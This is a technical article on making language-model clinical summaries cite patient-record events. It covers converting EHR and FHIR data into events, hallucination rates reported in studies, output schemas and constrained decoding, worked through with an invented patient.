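# Grounding language-model clinical text in structured patient records with event citations

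## Patient records, event IDs and unsupported statements

Large language models now summarise patient records, draft discharge letters and answer clinicians' questions about a patient's history. Demand for these uses comes largely from the size of the records. François Grolleau, a physician and researcher quoted in Stanford's (2026) account of a hospital pilot, says medicine involves too much information for any human to process. Models read quickly and write fluently, but they sometimes state findings that are not in the record, and readers cannot tell these statements from the rest by their wording.

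One safeguard against unsupported statements is to have the model cite the patient record for every claim. Software converts the record into a list of events, each with its own ID, and gives the model the list. The instructions forbid the model to use information about the patient from outside the supplied data, which are the events and notes it receives for the task, including any it retrieves with tools. They also require it to put the IDs of the supporting events after each claim, meaning the smallest statement in the output that someone could check on its own. A clinician or a program can then trace each claim to its source.

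### What a record holds and how a citation points into it

An electronic health record (EHR) is the hospital's stored record of a patient. Part of it is structured, with laboratory results, orders and doses stored in fixed fields for value, unit, time and status (an order may be active, completed or cancelled). A program can compare two such entries without interpreting any language. The rest is free text that doctors, nurses and therapists write in admission histories, progress notes and letters. It includes details the fields don't, such as why a doctor stopped a drug or how sure she was of a diagnosis. Notes are harder to cite precisely because one line can combine several kinds of information. For example, "CT clear yesterday, MRI if headache persists" contains a result, a relative date and a scan that may not happen.

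An event is one dated entry about one patient, with its value, unit and status. Its event ID is the unique label that the model writes as a citation. These seven events belong to an invented patient:

| Event ID | Time | Entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E01 | 2 March 08:10 | Creatinine 0.9 mg/dL |
| E02 | 3 March 14:05 | Contrast CT performed |
| E03 | 4 March 06:00 | Creatinine 1.1 mg/dL |
| E04 | 5 March 06:10 | Creatinine 1.4 mg/dL |
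| E05 | 3 March 09:00 | Vancomycin 1 g every 12 hours ordered |
| E06 | 3 March 10:15 | Vancomycin 1 g given |
| E07 | 4 March 07:30 | Temperature 38.6 °C |

The IDs are labels and are not in chronological order, so E05 came before E02. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that the kidneys clear from the blood, so a rising level suggests that they are filtering less well. Vancomycin, an antibiotic for serious bacterial infections, can harm the kidneys. Doctors have long suspected that the contrast dye used to make organs and vessels stand out on a CT scan can also harm them. A clinician reading the list would notice the creatinine and suspect the vancomycin or the dye, though no event in it records either as the cause.

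A correctly cited sentence about this patient would be "Creatinine rose from 0.9 mg/dL on 2 March to 1.4 mg/dL on 5 March (E01, E04)." Both events are in this patient's record, and their values and dates match the sentence.

The sentence "The patient received a second dose of vancomycin at 22:15 on 3 March (E09)" cites an event that is not in the record. The claim is plausible because the order was for a dose every 12 hours and the nurse gave the first at 10:15. The second dose may have been given, but nothing in the record shows it. A reference check would catch the missing ID, because it uses fixed rules to test whether a citation points to a real event for the right patient with a matching value and time. If the model had cited the order (E05) instead, a simple lookup of the ID would have succeeded, even though an order does not establish that anyone gave the drug. Catching that error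 requires a support check, in which a person or a model judges whether the cited event establishes the claim.

### Why a model writes what nobody recorded

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the instructions, the supplied data and the text it has written so far. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. The patient record affects the output only as text that shifts these probabilities, and the software doesn't look up an entry before the model writes a number. The model copies "1.4" from E04 by the same process it uses to continue a phrase that appeared in thousands of training documents. So when the record lacks information that documents of that type usually contain, the model tends to supply it anyway.

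In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 one emergency doctor's note for each of 100 visits and told it to include nothing that was absent from the note. Their tally of reviewers' comments lists 48 hallucinations. In 15 of them, GPT-4 filled a gap where the hospital had removed text to protect the patient's identity, in one case with the word "headache". Another 11 were specialist follow-up, and 7 were warnings about when to return to the emergency department. Discharge summaries normally contain such advice, but it was absent from these notes. Williams and colleagues remark that much of it suited the patient.

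Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace such guesses to two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns the patterns of a very large body of text, and they prove a lower bound on the errors that follow:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the chance that the model generates a plausible but wrong statement. The misclassification rate is how often the same model, used as a yes-or-no test of validity, fails on an even mix of valid and wrong statements. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of wrong ones, and δ measures miscalibration, which they argue is small after pretraining. For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, the model has little basis for telling valid statements from wrong ones, and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the bound implies a substantial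 error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

That result applies only loosely to summaries, because a summarising model has the facts in its input, though it may not use them. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. Their argument about the later stage of training is more relevant. Developers tune and compare models on tests that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. A model tuned under that rule has had little training in leaving the follow-up line blank.

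*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation, which is that models learn from clinical text containing incomplete entries, misspellings and ambiguous abbreviations. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. If that is right, the practical aim is to manage and disclose the errors, and requiring citations is one way to do so.

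### Kinds of error

A claim is grounded if the supplied data support every detail of it, including the patient, the value, the time and the degree of certainty. From here on, "hallucination" means a claim with no support in the supplied data. The invented part can be small. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries of simulated primary care*, one model-written summary reported a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control". The dose had gone up, but the recorded reason was that the patient tolerated the drug, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that could show worsening.

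Some hallucinations also contradict the record, as would a sentence that put the invented patient's creatinine at 0.9 on 5 March. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports a real case, in which a summary described the narrowing of a patient's aortic valve as "severe" instead of "moderate". Contradictions are in one respect easier to catch than pure additions, because the record contains the right value to compare with.

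An omission is a clinically relevant fact in the supplied data that the output leaves out. A summary could cite E01 and E03 correctly but skip E04, leaving the reader to think that the patient's kidneys were mostly fine. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a pending test, whose omission makes an open question look settled. It also describes a summary that presents an old medication as current. In that case, the drug and its record entry are real, and only the timing is wrong.

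A claim can match the record and still be medically wrong. Suppose the laboratory mislabelled a tube and the result in E04 came from another patient's blood. The claim "Creatinine was 1.4 mg/dL on 5 March (E04)" is then grounded but false. A mistaken diagnosis in a doctor's note can enter a summary the same way. Grounding means agreement with the record, so checking a sentence against the record will not expose errors in the record itself.

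Researchers define these categories differently, which considerably affects the numbers below. Kim and colleagues count any misleading medical content from a model as a hallucination, including faulty reasoning and outdated guidelines. *Large language models in healthcare* also counts clinically consequential omissions.

### How often models erred without a citation requirement

Two studies from 2025 supply the figures that people quote most readily, and at first sight they are hard to reconcile.

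Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, ran 18 experiments of 25 consultations each, nearly all of them mock primary-care appointments. In most experiments, GPT-4 (the release GPT-4-32k-0613) turned a transcript into a clinical note; one experiment tested notes by clinicians and another notes from a public dataset. Two doctors compared each sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. The reviewers rated 84 of these (44%) as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The notes omitted 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and about a sixth of those omissions were major. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the starting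 prompts.

Williams and colleagues used GPT-4-0613 to summarize their 100 emergency visits. They found at least one hallucination in 42% of the summaries, an omission in 47%, and what they call an inaccuracy in 10%. A third of the summaries had no errors. For the older GPT-3.5-turbo, 64% of the summaries contained a hallucination.

Most of the difference between 1.47% and 42% arises because Asgari and colleagues divide by the number of sentences, while Williams and colleagues divide by the number of documents. Hallucinations per document are similar in the two studies, at 0.42 per note (191 in 450 notes) and 0.48 per summary (48 in 100 summaries). The notes averaged 29 sentences, so if each sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of a hallucination, about 35% of notes (1 − 0.9853²⁹) would contain at least one. The true share was probably lower, because the errors clustered in certain experiments.

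The definitions differ as well. Asgari and colleagues count contradictions as hallucinations, and 56 of their 191 were of this kind. Williams and colleagues file a false statement under inaccuracy whenever the correct value stands in the note. One of their ten inaccuracies was a dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol) that a doctor had ordered and the patient never got, which is the same slip as citing E05 for a dose of vancomycin. Adding the ten inaccuracies brings their count to 58 per 100 summaries. Taking away the 15 filled redactions, which a live hospital record would not provoke, brings it back to 43. (One of those 15 was also the most dangerous hallucination in the study: GPT-4 filled the gap with vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the patient had a migraine.)

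The tasks also differed, so some of this agreement is coincidence. A transcript contains whatever plan the doctor spoke aloud, whereas an emergency note may contain nothing about follow-up, and GPT-4 invented much of its unsupported content where that information was missing. Omission counts remain far apart even after changing the unit, at 3.8 per note for Asgari and colleagues and about 0.6 per summary for Williams and colleagues. Reviewers have to decide what the text should have included before they can count an omission.

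Both hallucination rates depend on how GPT-4 was prompted. When Asgari and colleagues had the model list the facts in the transcript before writing the note, hallucinations rose to 54 over 25 notes, from 9 with a structured prompt that skipped this step. That experiment produced more than a quarter of all the hallucinations in the study. Both GPT-4 releases date from June 2023 and are several generations behind current models, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

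The definition of an unsupported statement can greatly change the measured hallucination rate. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), the research group of Augnito, a vendor of clinical documentation software, had a model judge (a language model that carries out support checks) assess 100 model-written notes twice. When the judge had to flag everything that the transcript did not state outright, the mean hallucination rate was 35.2%. When it could accept paraphrase and reasonable clinical inference, and consult medical terminology databases, the rate was 9.1%, and human annotators arrived at 10.4%. The looser rule accepts "likely peptic ulcer disease" for a patient who describes burning stomach pain and takes antacids. That may be fair for a doctor's note, since diagnosis is part of a doctor's job, though a vendor has an obvious interest in the lower number. The rule is poorly suited to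 a system that is supposed to cite an event for every claim. Published rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, which is not surprising when definitions can differ this much.

Hallucination rates also vary between studies that use the same error scheme. Nakano and Imura (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, applied Asgari and colleagues' categories to drafts from real records at a hospital in Kyoto. They found 19 hallucinations in 11 drafts, about four times as many per document as Asgari and colleagues found using mock consultations. The sample is tiny and the vendor did not disclose the model, so this is weak evidence about newer systems, but it does suggest that mock consultations may understate how often these systems hallucinate.

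Doctors also write things that their sources do not support. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), blinded reviewers of 100 hospital stays found an average of 2.91 errors of all kinds per model-written summary and 1.82 per physician-written one. When only unsupported facts are counted, doctors can have more. *Reverse Probing* (2026) reports on two sets of 100 patient summaries in which medical experts had marked every passage that the hospital-course text did not support. The doctors' summaries averaged 2.86 such passages and the models' averaged 1.14. The doctors' additions may still be true, since a doctor has met the patient and read the rest of the chart. A model has only the supplied data, so any fact about the patient that it adds beyond that data is a guess.

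## Turning a patient record into events a model can cite

Hospital databases spread a patient's history across dozens of tables that different departments fill for ordering, charting and billing, and notes are stored separately. Before a model can cite anything, software has to pick the relevant rows, turn them into dated events and give each event an ID. Choices at this stage limit what a citation can later prove. If the software drops the field that marks a refused dose, a model can cite the event correctly and still report that the patient got the drug.

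### From database rows to events

*EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that converts patient records into events using fixed rules, so no language model writes the events. The program produced 846.4 million events from three datasets, including MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. Each event links to the file and row it came from, so an auditor can find the original entry.

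The first step is to choose sources. A missing table is especially harmful when the model may use only the supplied data, because an unloaded table looks the same to it as an empty one. If the software never read the table of given doses, for example, every drug would appear to have been ordered but never given. Yang and colleagues require a stated reason for every file and column that the program skips, and the program sets rejected rows aside for review.

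The software then splits rows that hold more than one fact, so a blood pressure of 120/80 becomes two events. It also merges rows that repeat the same fact. In the Johns Hopkins data, 75.1 million rows became 33.4 million events, with about three source links per event. Two drug entries that differ in dose, unit, route, status or end time stay separate. If merged rows disagree on another field, a preset rule determines whether the software keeps the earliest value or blanks the field and flags it.

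Each event needs enough detail for someone to check a claim against it. *ClinEnv* (2026), a simulated hospital for testing AI agents, keeps a laboratory result's source table, time, label, value, unit, reference range and flag. The unit matters because the invented patient's creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL would be 124 in a hospital that reports µmol/L. EHR2Trace stores the original value and unit beside any converted ones.

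A drug's status is easy to lose because ordering, dispensing and giving it each leave a separate record. One patient in the public demonstration subset of MIMIC-IV had an order for an influenza vaccine, a dispensing entry for it marked "Discontinued", and a saline flush charted as "Not Flushed". Yang and colleagues' program flags the flush as not administered, whereas a converter that kept only names and times would list it as a treatment. They also found that, in a published conversion of the same subset into OMOP, a common research format, all the drug rows have the same type code, so the code can't distinguish a drug that was ordered from one that was given.

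A blood test has two times, one when the nurse takes the sample and another when the result reaches the record. In the demonstration subset, the information became available later than the event for 71% of timed events. One patient's thyroid sample was taken at hour 40 of the stay and the result arrived at hour 48, so a summary of what the doctors knew at hour 44 has to leave out the result. The result of another patient's lung washing, done in the fourth week of the stay, arrived two months later.

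Yang and colleagues trained a model to predict a stand-in for death, using diagnoses backdated to before anyone had recorded them. It scored 0.965 on test records backdated the same way (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but only 0.642 when information not yet available was removed from the test records. This problem affects discharge summaries less, since most results are in by the time someone writes them, but it fully affects evaluations that use old records to simulate writing a summary mid-stay.

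Once the times are settled, the events are easy to sort, except for entries with no time. EHR2Trace gives some of these a stand-in time, such as the arrival time for measurements taken at emergency triage, and flags the substitution.

Yang and colleagues planted 28 faults to test the checks that run on the finished output, and the checks found them all. This is weak evidence, because the same team chose the faults and wrote the checks. It is more informative that, when they removed the 21 checks that compare one layer of the data with another, the remaining 34 found only 13 of the faults. An event can be well formed and still wrong, and inspecting the output alone will often miss the error.

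### FHIR and its identifiers

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is the standard format for exchanging health data, and the standards body HL7 publishes it. A FHIR record consists of resources, which are small documents of fixed types. An Observation holds a measurement, a MedicationRequest holds a drug order and a MedicationAdministration holds a dose given. The invented patient's last creatinine result, E04, might look like this with most optional fields omitted:

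```
{ "resourceType": "Observation",
  "id": "obs-7f31",
  "meta": { "versionId": "1" },
  "status": "final",
  "subject": { "reference": "Patient/p-204" },
  "code": { "text": "Creatinine" },
  "effectiveDateTime": "2026-03-05T06:10:00Z",
  "valueQuantity": { "value": 1.4, "unit": "mg/dL" } }
```

This is nearly an event already, and a program can use the pointer to the patient to confirm that a citation concerns the right person. Real FHIR data is less tidy. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) explains that two hospitals can store the same clinical fact in different resource types or fields. Conversion rules written for one hospital may therefore fail at the next. A MedicationRequest alone also does not show that the patient is taking the drug, as with the vancomycin order E05. *EHRSummarizer* (2026), a design for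 FHIR-based summaries, makes the same point.

The ID in the first lines is a logical ID, which is assigned by the server that stores the resource. NHS Digital's guidance page *Identifiers* contrasts it with business identifiers such as the NHS number, which systems can share. According to HL7, a resource may need a new logical ID when it moves between systems, and references to the old one then need updating. A citation in a stored discharge letter is one of those references, and nobody is likely to update the letter. A hospital that keeps cited summaries therefore has to record which server each ID belongs to, or keep its own copy of the events.

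The content behind an ID can change too. If the laboratory corrected E04 from 1.4 to 1.2, the resource would keep its ID and get a new versionId. A FHIR reference can include the version, according to athenahealth's copy of the specification. A citation should include it, or a sentence that was right when the model wrote it will fail a later check for no visible reason.

Models that query FHIR servers themselves can also use the wrong identifier. *GRASP* (2026) develops written skills for AI agents, including one against searching for results with the hospital's record number where the server expects the Patient resource's ID. Such a search may return nothing, which is also what a search would return if the patient had never had the test.

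### How much one event should hold

Citations are easier to check when each ID covers less of the record. If the invented patient's whole admission had a single ID, the model could cite it after every sentence and never point to the wrong place, even after the sentence about a second dose of vancomycin that nobody recorded. Checking that sentence would mean reading the entire stay. An ID for each note cuts the search to about a page. With an ID for each result, a program can compare the number in the sentence with the number in the event, and a doctor can do so at a glance.

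Turning a patient record into citable events produces a long list. *VISTA Architect* (Kiiskinen, Fries and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford system that prepares patient histories for meetings of cancer specialists. The system first gives each item in the record, such as a note, measurement or drug entry, its own node in a graph. The median patient had 3,608 nodes, and a quarter of patients had more than 11,600. Splitting up the text of notes also produces many events. In *CliniCIRCA* (Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2026), a model divided 52 discharge summaries into the smallest statements that kept their clinical meaning. It made 15,891 events from about 92,000 words, or about one for every six words.

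Very small events can also lose their context. A bacterial culture is hard to interpret without knowing which specimen it came from, and "1.4" means nothing without the label "creatinine", so every event has to repeat some of the surrounding information.

A sensible compromise is to keep an ID for every result, so that a citation still leads to one number, and shorten the list by presenting the results more compactly. Tests from one blood sample can share a heading that gives the time. For a day of hourly pulse readings, code can list only the lowest and highest, each with its own ID, and let the model request the rest.

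### Fitting the record into the model's input

Even with a well-chosen list of events, the layout of the text given to the model affects the result. Rauf and Papay (2026), in *Medical Summarization in Practice*, tested this on a summarisation system in pilot use at a German hospital. Privacy rules required patient data to stay on the premises, so they used Mistral Small 3.2, which can run on modest local hardware, without further training. Their software divides each hospital stay into fixed time windows and groups the events in each window by category, such as vital signs, laboratory results or drugs.

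They encoded the FHIR records of 31 internal-medicine patients in four ways: flat text without structure, JSON (the nested format of the example above), Markdown headings and bullets, and XML-style tags of their own design. Three clinicians rated the resulting summaries from 1 to 5 on clarity, completeness, medical precision and readability. The averages were:

| Encoding | Short stays | Medium stays | Long stays | All |
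| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat text | 2.50 | 2.90 | 2.15 | 2.61 |
| JSON | 2.62 | 3.21 | 3.21 | 3.02 |
| Markdown | 2.84 | 2.96 | 3.09 | 2.95 |
| XML-style tags | 2.09 | 2.92 | 2.39 | 2.53 |

JSON and Markdown both scored significantly higher than flat text overall. The gap was widest for long stays, where flat text scored more than a point below JSON. XML-style tags brought no overall gain, and Rauf and Papay suspect that the model had seen little text like them in training. In their comments on JSON and flat-text summaries, the clinicians noted invented follow-up steps in the flat-text version, the same kind of addition that Williams and colleagues found in emergency summaries. The study tested one model on 31 patients, so JSON's small lead over Markdown could easily be chance. Even JSON averaged only 3 out of 5.

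The best format probably depends on the model as well. In *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, Pator (2026) gave five open models the medication records of 200 synthetic patients and asked them to list each patient's current drugs. Pator scored each list by F1, which combines precision (the share of listed drugs that were correct) with recall (the share of correct drugs that the model listed). Mistral-7B scored 0.91 when the record was written as plain sentences and 0.72 when it was JSON. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B did slightly better with JSON, scoring 0.996 against 0.985 with sentences. However, the sentences stood under headings that already separated current drugs from past ones, which was most of the task, so the comparison doesn't test format alone.

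Four of Pator's five models left out drugs more often than they invented them, and the fifth produced nothing usable. Across those four, precision was higher than recall in 15 of the 16 pairings of model and format and equal to it in the other. The smaller models began to miss drugs once a patient had more than about seven to ten of them.

Neither study shows how layout affects citations. Pator's software removed the ID field from every record before it reached the model, and Rauf and Papay define an event as a category, a value and a timestamp, with no ID.

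Some records are too long for any layout. Pator cites a figure of more than 800,000 lines of JSON for a single patient's full FHIR record. *TRACER* (Durante, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that answers questions about intensive-care stays from bedside video and structured records. For two patients, the structured records alone took 131,000 and 420,000 tokens. The model can instead retrieve the data it needs through tools. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite answered 83.8% of the record-only questions correctly when the prompt contained the record and 475 video frames, and 96.2% when it used tools. These results cover 26 questions about two patients, so they only suggest that tools help.

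Retrieval tools can introduce their own errors. *EHR-MCP* (Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) connected GPT-4.1 to the database of Keio University Hospital in Tokyo and ran six retrieval tasks on eight patients, ten times each. The model always picked the right tool but sometimes requested the wrong dates. To find the white cell count closest to a given day, it sometimes requested such a long period that the results hit the record limit, or requested only that day and missed the result. For one patient, it got this wrong in five of ten runs. A claim based on such a search can be grounded in the retrieved records but still false, because the correct result was not retrieved.

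In another run the antibiotic data were unavailable, and GPT-4.1's answer listed ceftriaxone and vancomycin, two drugs from the formatting example in its prompt. Requiring an event ID would have made that error easy to catch, as long as no ID in the example matched a real event.

Retrieval can fail independently of writing, so it makes sense to measure it separately. *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) compares the resources an agent fetched with the ones the question required, before evaluating the answer.

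### What the tables leave out

Structured rows make the best events, but they cover only part of what doctors write about. In *Text Knows What, Tables Know When*, Kumar, Noroozizadeh and colleagues (2026) searched the tables for 8,439 events that a language model had extracted from hospital text, matching each event against the tables from the same stay.

| Result of the search | Share of events |
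| --- | --- |
| Adequate match at about the right time | 33.5% |
| No counterpart in the tables | 35.1% |
| Related row at a different time | 17.3% |
| Related row with a different clinical meaning | 9.5% |
| Matching row without an important detail, such as severity | 4.6% |

The events without a counterpart included "substernal chest pain for 1 day", "no seizure-like activity" and "pain resolved". A doctor reading a summary would want most of these, and the chest pain may be why the patient came in.

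The percentages are rough because a model wrote the events and software matched them to table rows by similarity of wording. When Kumar and colleagues compared model-written timelines with ones that medical experts had made by hand, the best model recovered about half of the experts' events. Some of the mismatches in time may also come from the tables, where a timestamp can mean the time of ordering, collection, result or charting. The percentages also leave out table rows that the text never mentions, because the search ran only from the text to the tables. Still, so many events lack a good match that better matching probably wouldn't remove the problem.

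A designer can exclude the notes, so that every citation leads to a row with a value and a time, and fixed rules can do much of the checking. This works for a narrow task, such as reporting a patient's kidney function over the past week, but is poorly suited to a discharge summary because the model would have to omit or invent the symptoms and the clinical reasoning.

The other choice is to cite spans of notes. Software can number the sentences in each note, so that N3.12 means the twelfth sentence of the third note, and store the author and date with each sentence. A reference check can confirm that the sentence exists, belongs to the patient and contains any words the model quotes, but it would also accept "CT clear yesterday, MRI if headache persists" as a citation for an MRI that never took place. Note spans therefore depend much more on support checks, and they repeat any mistakes the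 doctor made or copied. These drawbacks seem acceptable for any summary meant to tell the patient's story.

### When a model writes the events

Many systems go further and have a language model turn the notes into events. This is useful because five notes that mention the same operation become one dated entry. Kiiskinen and colleagues build such a timeline on top of their graph of original entries, and date each event by when it probably happened rather than when it was recorded. Across 1,180 patients, the system was right on 96.4% of 17,700 items, such as diagnosis, previous surgery and allergies. But an event written by a model is a claim that may already be wrong when it is cited.

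Zhang and colleagues give the most detailed count of errors in such events. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the 15,891 events and either dated each one or labeled it as predating the admission or having unclear timing. Reviewers working with two psychiatric clinicians then checked every event against its discharge summary and found 629 errors (3.96% of events), or about 12 per summary.

The content was nearly always faithful, and 608 of the errors concerned time. In 175 cases the model had put a date on a standing fact, usually a drug the patient already took at home. Such a drug can then look like a treatment that began on the day of admission. A sentence saying so would pass a reference check, because it would cite a real event with a matching name and date. The 21 errors that did not concern time included seven hallucinations, and some made a doctor's hedged wording firmer. In a few, the model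 added "twice daily" to a drug for which the note gave no frequency.

A model judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not reliably find these errors. It missed 169 of the 175 wrongly dated standing facts but flagged events that the reviewers had not, so its total of 602 timing errors was close to their 608. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote summaries from the corrected events, the same judge flagged 262 errors, of which the reviewers upheld 39.

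Errors can build up when a model writes events from the output of other models. In Durante and colleagues' system, one model labels each minute of bedside video, another combines 60 minutes of labels with the medication log into an hourly report, and a third uses the reports as evidence to answer questions. The instructions for the hourly reports require a time for every event. Durante and colleagues audited ten reports and found that the minute labels and medication log clearly supported 129 of the 153 claims (84.3%) that could be checked against them.

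Half of the 24 errors were claims whose cited minutes only partly showed the action. Three misdescribed how much the patient had moved, and three were false claims that an action had not occurred. The remaining six were false claims that the patient got no medication in an hour when the log recorded some. These came from three reports, each of which made the mistake once and repeated it in a later section. When a report named a drug, the drug, dose, route and minute were correct. The sample was small, with ten reports on two patients, and an audit of claims cannot detect what a report left out.

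The 84% may also overstate the reports' accuracy, because the audit treated the minute labels as correct. On 397 hand-labelled clips, the model that produced those labels detected only 53% of the actions present, and about a quarter of the actions it reported were not there, so a claim in an hourly report can match the minute labels and still be wrong about what happened at the bedside.

If an hourly report contains the false statement "no sedative given between 14:00 and 15:00" and the third model cites it, the citation passes both a reference check and a support check that uses only the report. The checker has to go back to the medication log to catch the error. A model-written event should therefore include the IDs of the original entries behind it, as Kiiskinen and colleagues' events do, and any check of a citation should follow those IDs to an entry that no model wrote.

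## Making the model cite events and keep to the supplied data

Once the record is a list of events, a designer still has to make the model cite them. The loosest method is an instruction in the prompt. Stricter methods use software to enforce an output format, limit the IDs the output can contain, or write the citations and numbers for the model. Software can guarantee that every claim has a citation and that every citation points to a real event, but it can't guarantee in the same way that the event supports the claim.

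### Instructions in the prompt

Suppose a doctor asks for a short account of the invented patient's kidney function and vancomycin treatment. The prompt could be:

```
Summarise this patient's kidney function and vancomycin treatment.
Use only the events below. Add no facts about the patient from elsewhere.
After each claim, give the IDs of the events that support it.
If no event supports a claim, leave the claim out.
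```

E01 | 2 March 08:10 | Creatinine 0.9 mg/dL
E02 | 3 March 14:05 | Contrast CT performed
(E03 to E07 follow in the same form)
```

The ban covers facts about the patient and not medical knowledge in general, because the model has to know that creatinine is a sign of kidney function. A model might return this (the output is invented, like the patient):

> Creatinine rose from 0.9 mg/dL on 2 March to 1.4 mg/dL on 5 March (E01, E04). The patient received a second dose of vancomycin at 22:15 on 3 March (E09). Contrast damaged the kidneys (E02, E04).

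Only the sentence about creatinine is grounded, because E09 doesn't exist and no event records what harmed the kidneys. The prompt forbids both errors, but an instruction only makes them less likely. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-4 write emergency summaries under a similar ban, it still invented facts.

Models do not always follow the citation format. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, told a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer only from five numbered passages, end each sentence with exactly one citation, and reply "I don't know" if the passages lacked the answer. About 10% of its answers broke the format on a set of Wikipedia questions, and about 30% on a set of web questions with longer answers. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs*, saw larger models leave out citations when answering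 questions about hospital notes. Their program described the error to the model and let it try again, up to five times.

Asking for citations can also lead the model to invent references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited ten commercial models and found no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't ask for any, so every fabricated reference in the audit followed a request to cite. Those were academic references from the models' memory, which are much easier to get wrong than IDs from a list in the prompt. Still, E09 is the same kind of error, and software can remove it completely.

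### A required field for event IDs

A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields that an output must contain. This one, in JSON, requires each claim to have a text and at least one event ID:

```
"claims": { "type": "array", "items": {
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["text", "events"],
  "properties": {
    "text":   { "type": "string" },
    "events": { "type": "array", "minItems": 1,
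                "items": { "type": "string" } } } } }
```

With the same request and events, the model might return:

```
{ "claims": [
  { "text": "Creatinine rose from 0.9 mg/dL on 2 March to 1.4 mg/dL on 5 March.",
    "events": ["E01", "E04"] },
  { "text": "The patient received a second dose of vancomycin at 22:15 on 3 March.",
    "events": ["E09"] },
  { "text": "Contrast damaged the kidneys.",
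    "events": ["E02", "E04"] } ] }
```

The schema now requires a citation for each claim, and a program can read the IDs without searching through prose. But the schema accepts any string as an ID, so E09 still appears in the output. It also doesn't prevent the model from putting two claims into one text field and citing events for only one of them.

A schema also needs enforcement, because a model may not follow one that appears only in the prompt. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) reports that vendors' own structured-output features differ in how strictly they enforce a schema. It cites a test of six enforcement programs on ten thousand real schemas, which found that support for individual schema features varied substantially. A hospital should therefore test whether its system rejects an empty list or an unknown ID.

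### Limiting the IDs the model can write

To exclude E09, the designer replaces "any string" with the list of supplied IDs:

```
"items": { "enum": ["E01", "E02", "E03", "E04", "E05", "E06", "E07"] }
```

Constrained decoding enforces this list while the model is writing. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the general procedure. Before each new token, the software tests every token in the vocabulary against the constraint, gives those that would violate it zero probability, and picks from the rest. For IDs, the software can store the valid ones as a tree, as *GRAFT* (2026) does for identifiers of scientific papers. In the invented patient's tree, only the digits 1 to 7 can follow "E0", so the model cannot write a 9 there.

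The model therefore can't cite an event that does not exist. It can't cite another patient's event either, as long as the list contains only this patient's events. If the model retrieves more events with tools, the software has to add their IDs to the list before the model writes the summary.

The claim that contrast damaged the kidneys, which cites E02 and E04, passes unchanged because both IDs are on the list and the constraint doesn't apply to the claim's wording. The invented vancomycin dose can also remain, with a different citation. Suppose that after "E0" the model would have written 9 with probability 0.60, 5 with 0.25, 6 with 0.10 and the other digits with 0.05 in total. Once the software blocks the 9, it scales the remaining 0.40 up to 1, which raises the probability of E05 to 0.625. If the model then writes 5, the fabricated dose cites the real vancomycin order, and a simple lookup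 of the ID no longer catches it.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give a proof that helps to explain what went wrong. If a model would write the correct answer with probability P, then under the constraint it does so with probability

P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where each Z is the share of probability that the constraint leaves available at one step on the way to the correct answer. No Z is greater than 1, so the constraint can't make the correct answer less likely. The proof assumes, however, that the constraint permits the correct answer. No event supports the 22:15 dose, so the correct entry for that claim is an empty list, and a schema that demands at least one ID forbids it.

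The designer should therefore allow an empty list and have the software withhold or flag any claim that comes with one. Putting the "events" field before the "text" field may also help, because the model would then select the event IDs first and write the claim with them in its context. That change takes almost no work, but it needs testing on patient records.

Several earlier studies found that constrained decoding made models reason worse. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of that loss to unfair comparisons, in which the constrained and unconstrained models were given different prompts or output formats. They tested eleven open models on mathematics and letter puzzles, using the same prompt and format for both methods. Constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding, and limiting the answers to valid ones gave the most consistent gains. Constraining only the final answer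 raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on a letter puzzle from 86.8% to 89.9%.

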